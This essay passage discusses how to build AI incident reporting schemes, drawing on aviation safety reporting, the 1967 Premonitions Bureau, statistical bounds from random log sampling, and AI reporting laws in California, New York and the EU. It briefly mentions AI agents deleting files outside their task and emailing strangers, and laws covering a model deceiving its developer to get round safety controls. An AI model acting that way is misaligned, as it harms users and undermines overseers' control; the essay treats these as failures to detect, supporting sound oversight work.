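No single group sees every failure. In the longer 2025 version of their study, Wei and Heim describe the reporting of collisions between airliners and wildlife, mostly birds, as a success. By one estimate, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, receives reports of 91% of these collisions. Most of the reports come through one central system, but at least ten other systems contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had already sent.

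An AI scheme would similarly need separate reporting routes for users, company staff, outside researchers, and people who never used the system but were harmed by it. More routes would also produce more duplicate reports, so each report needs enough detail for an editor to match it with others about the same event.

The trigger for a report should be something the reporter can see. "Report any case in which an agent deleted files outside its task" is much harder to argue with than "Report any serious malfunction", because people can disagree about what is serious. Loose wording led to missed reports under some American states' data-breach laws, which excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the key. Wei and Heim cite a finding that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that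 closed this loophole.

Near misses are worth collecting because there are so many of them, up to 300 for every harmful event by one estimate from medicine. Reporting schemes in other industries often require reports of deaths and serious injuries and invite reports of near misses.

### How American aviation persuaded pilots to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but there was no system for telling other airlines.

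The FAA launched a reporting programme in 1975. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the programme had received no reports after six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the system wouldn't work if the agency received the reports itself, since it could suspend a pilot's licence. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, took over the collection in April 1976 through what is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

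FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protections. NASA removes anything that might identify the people involved, and the FAA promises not to ask for it. The FAA also can't use a report in enforcement. If it learns of a violation some other way, it may still record it, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
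- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it

The protection does not cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names still attached.

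Pilots and others in aviation had sent the system 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, including 106,087 that year, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They can telephone the reporter with questions, and they send an alert if the hazard is urgent. One alert led Los Angeles airport to repaint a confusing marking near a runway. The analysts then return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name, as a receipt, and NASA destroys the original.

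### Two million reports and no rate

The FAA's guide to the database advises that the information "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Some people don't report because they have never heard of the system or see no reason to, and nobody checks most of the accounts.

The promise of protection also changes which events people report. Air traffic control computers detect when an aircraft strays from its assigned altitude and comes too close to another. A pilot who knows that a computer has caught the mistake has a stronger reason to send a form to NASA than a pilot whose mistake nobody noticed, so the collection overrepresents errors that machines already catch.

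The number of reports also fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, but airlines had grounded much of their fleets because of the pandemic, so flying had probably not become 39% safer.

The reports do give a minimum count. Aviation staff reported 29,434 cases of aircraft overshooting an assigned altitude between 1987 and 1992, so at least about that many must have happened. That was enough to show that pilots and controllers had a problem to fix.

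The same design failed on the railways. American regulators set up a confidential scheme, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join. These companies compete fiercely and share little about their models, and their staff have almost no unions to negotiate protections for them. I would add that the FAA's four conditions protect individuals who make honest mistakes, whereas an AI company seeking the same protection might have profited from its mistake.

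### What goes in the report

Gurney's four items apply to AI with little change. A report should record what the system did, what harm followed, and when each occurred. It should also record when the reporter first wrote any of this down.

Ezell and colleagues would include in the report the less sensitive records that help to explain what an AI agent did, such as the exact version of the model and a redacted log. The company should keep the rest in case an investigator asks for them.

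An AI company should freeze the relevant log on the day a report arrives, before anyone has decided whether the report is important, because it might otherwise delete the log before anyone can examine it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a rule violation. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. The Philadelphia police learned of the false murder tip after 81 days, seven weeks after a company with a strict 30-day rule would have deleted the log.

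The form could also ask "What prompted you to report this today?", which adds almost no work. If 40 people report rogue agents in a week and 30 of them mention the same television programme, an analyst knows not to treat the surge as evidence of a sudden change in the agents. The analyst can't tell from the answers how many of the 30 would have reported anyway.

### The Premonitions Bureau

A British experiment in 1967 tested how much a dated record alone can achieve. In October 1966, a heap of colliery waste had slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 144 people, most of them children. John Barker, a psychiatrist, appealed through the London *Evening Standard* to hear from people who had foreseen the disaster. He received 76 replies, but they had the same weakness as Gurney's letters, because the writers already knew what had happened.

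So in January 1967 Barker and Peter Fairley, the newspaper's science correspondent, opened the Premonitions Bureau. Readers sent in their premonitions, and the staff dated and filed each one, then waited to see whether it came true. They collected just over 700 predictions and counted 18 as hits. Two people, a music teacher and a telephone operator, made 12 of the 18.

The Bureau got two things right: nobody could improve a premonition after the event, and the misses stayed in the file with the hits. Its records therefore show the proportion of hits, about 1 in 40, which Gurney could not have worked out from his letters.

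The Bureau had no strict rule for what counted as a hit. In March 1967 the telephone operator predicted an air crash with 123 or 124 deaths, and a month later an airliner crashed in Cyprus, killing 126. But airliners crashed often in the 1960s. If there were two fatal crashes a month on average, a prediction of a crash within the next month that gave no death toll would come true about 86% of the time. The predicted death toll makes the match more impressive only if someone had decided beforehand how close it had to be.

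If each prediction had a 1 in 40 chance of resembling something in the news, luck would account for all 18 hits. Barker could have estimated that chance by having someone who didn't know the dates compare the predictions with news from other, randomly chosen months. If they matched the wrong months just as often, luck would be enough to explain the hits. Judging the two star forecasters also requires knowing how many predictions they made, since 12 hits would be astonishing from 20 predictions but not from 400.

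### Regular returns and surveys

Under most schemes, a company that has nothing to report and a company that never looked both send nothing. A quarterly return that every company files, even if the answer is "none", separates the companies that answered from those that didn't, much as the Census forms had room for "No" answers.

The return needs to state how the company searched for incidents, because "none" means little from a company that didn't search. It should also give the exposure used as the denominator, defined the same way every quarter.

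Asking people directly is another way to hear about uneventful cases, but it is difficult to do well. From 2001 to 2004, interviewers telephoned pilots for NASA and asked how far they had flown and how many safety problems they had met, which in principle is enough to calculate a rate. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that this approach was attractive because voluntary reports can't produce statistically valid measures of safety.

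The survey had common faults. The National Research Council found that many pilots gave implausibly large numbers or rounded their answers, and that the sample had too many pilots of wide-body aircraft. Some questions covered things a pilot couldn't have known without an analysis after the flight. To protect the pilots' identities, NASA released the dates only by year, which hid any change within a year. The Council advised against using the published data for rates or trends. It still thought surveys could work, and suggested asking pilots to check their logbooks.

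Flight recorders don't rely on anyone's memory. They record what the aircraft did, though not what the pilot intended, and airlines can analyse the data from every flight of a suitably equipped aircraft, including uneventful flights.

### Random samples of logs

AI companies already hold session records similar to flight-recorder data. An outside reviewer could read a random sample from the complete list of sessions and count the failures. Because the sample is random, the selection would not depend on what anyone considers newsworthy.

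Say that reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no failure of a certain kind. The true rate may still not be zero. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each session, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^10,000. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000.

If the true rate were higher than about 3 in 10,000, a sample of this size would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below that figure. For any large sample with no failures, dividing three by the sample size gives the equivalent upper limit.

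This bound is useful for a failure such as deleting the wrong file, but it is far too loose for a catastrophe. On a service with 100 million sessions a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 30,000 failures a day. To show that something happens less than once in 100 million sessions, the reviewers would have to read 300 million sessions without finding a case.

Reviewers can do better by letting software sort the sessions first, provided they also check some of the sessions it doesn't flag. In an invented example, software flags 10,000 of 10 million sessions. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged sessions and find 200 real failures, which implies about 2,000 among all those flagged. They also read 10,000 unflagged sessions and find none. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 could still produce that result, and at that rate the unflagged sessions would contain nearly 3,000 failures. The total could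 therefore be anywhere from about 2,000 to 5,000, with most of the uncertainty coming from the unflagged sessions.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they miss half, the upper limit doubles. The calculation also covers only the sessions on the list, so it excludes customers whose logs the company never stores.

### Follow-up and publication

A first report can be short. Wei and Heim favour asking companies to report severe incidents promptly and letting them add their findings later. Someone independent then has to investigate. In American transport, the National Transportation Safety Board does this, and it can't punish anyone. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, has proposed an equivalent for AI.

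Keeping reporters' identities secret makes it harder to follow up. Once NASA has destroyed a pilot's original form, nobody can go back to the pilot years later with a new question, as Gurney did when he wrote to his witnesses. An AI scheme could have an independent body hold the reporter's name for a fixed period, which would allow follow-up questions but require the reporter to trust that body.

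Reports should be published with both the count and its context. A quarterly entry might read: *14 reports of deleted files in 60 million agent sessions; five reporters prompted by news coverage; two further cases found in 10,000 sessions chosen at random.* Readers could then see that the 14 reports are a tiny fraction of the total, since two cases in 10,000 sessions implies roughly 12,000 cases in 60 million.

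The table pairs each fault with its main remedy.

| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Collectors decide what counts after seeing the cases | Fixed definitions, with a date on every change | Kinds of failure that nobody foresaw |
| Memory alters details and dates | Save the log at once | Harm outside the log, and failures noticed after its deletion |
| A count hides the amount of use | Report exposure with every count | Disagreement over the right denominator |
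| Silence looks like safety | Regular returns that include "none" | Companies that answer "none" without looking hard |
| Publicity brings in reports | Ask what prompted each report | How many would have come anyway |
| Vivid events crowd out dull ones | Random samples of logs, reviewed by outsiders | Very rare events, and harms that no single log reveals |

Unfair loan refusals are one harm that no single log reveals.

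### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53 already requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". According to National Law Review, these include death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. A California Assembly committee analysis gives the threshold for catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

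According to McGuireWoods (2025), developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. From 2027, the state's emergency office will publish an anonymized annual summary. Large developers must also send that office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). This is the closest the law comes to regular reporting, although it covers risk assessments and not counts of failures.

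New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could in principle ask for exposure figures.

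The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office. Article 73 requires reports to national authorities about incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Article 73 duty is on hold in practice. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

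The United States has no general federal requirement to report AI incidents. A bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and create a path towards federal reporting. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) expects a hard political fight over its thresholds.

### What a legal duty fixes

A legal duty to report can overcome a company's reluctance to disclose what it knows. It also gives the authorities a report whether or not a journalist takes an interest in the incident. Wei and Heim cite a finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10%.

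A duty to report does much less about harms the company hasn't noticed. In the earlier invented example, a database recorded about 33% of shocking chatbot outbursts and 0.2% of unfair loan refusals. If a perfectly obeyed law raised the chances of disclosure and capture to 100%, those figures would rise to about 58% and 3.6%. Unfair loan refusals would be 17 times as likely to be recorded, but 96% of them would still be missing because nobody had detected them, traced them to AI or kept the evidence.

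That calculation also assumes that the law covers loan refusals. California's law does not, so their inclusion probability under it would be zero. The professor's deleted lecture notes and the false tip to the police would probably not qualify either. A legal duty therefore keeps the bias towards dramatic events, because its high threshold excludes most others. None of these laws requires a company to state how many uneventful sessions there were for each incident.

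A duty to report what one finds can discourage companies from looking. Wei and Heim warn that firms may keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court. Random sampling by outsiders would help because it doesn't depend on the company's willingness to look.

### Privacy, liability and cost

Random sampling raises a privacy problem because it mostly exposes innocent conversations, including people's medical worries and marital troubles, whereas a search for suspicious conversations exposes fewer of these. Reviewers could work inside the company on copies without names and take away only the totals. Some users would still reasonably object, and a person's story may identify them even without a name.

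Liability is the harder problem. McGregor points out that a record of harm is what a plaintiff's lawyer wants. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's legal exposure. That may produce safer products, but it would leave outsiders with few incidents to count. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database, is more hopeful. It argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that a company that took part and fixed its faults could show a court that it had acted reasonably.

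One compromise, drawn from aviation, is to protect the report but not the underlying facts. A court could refuse to admit what an engineer told the scheme, but an injured person could still sue using logs and other evidence. In a survey of American doctors that Wei and Heim cite, 72% said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports.

McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, where they have experience and companies object less. This is politically sensible but a poor way to correct salience bias, because a stolen model is already likely to attract attention, unlike a child's gradual dependence on a chatbot.

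The cost depends on the method. At five minutes each, reading 10,000 sessions would take one person about five months, and an agent's log can take far longer. A large developer can afford that every quarter, but a small company probably can't. New York will charge large developers for the office that regulates them. Overlapping rules add to the expense. American cybersecurity already has at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies.

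### Keeping voluntary channels open

A designer who has good samples and compulsory reports should still keep the voluntary channels open, despite their bias, because a rule can require reports only of things that its drafters thought of. A reviewer with a checklist may also miss a new kind of failure that a puzzled user reports with a screenshot.

CSET recommends using three channels together: compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people in the industry, and reports from the public. The records should keep the three channels separate. If an analyst adds 200 letters from the public to two cases found in a random sample, the total of 202 can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

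Reviewers can still use the letters to decide what to look for. If several users report that an agent has emailed strangers, reviewers can define that failure precisely and search for it in the next random sample to estimate how often it happens.
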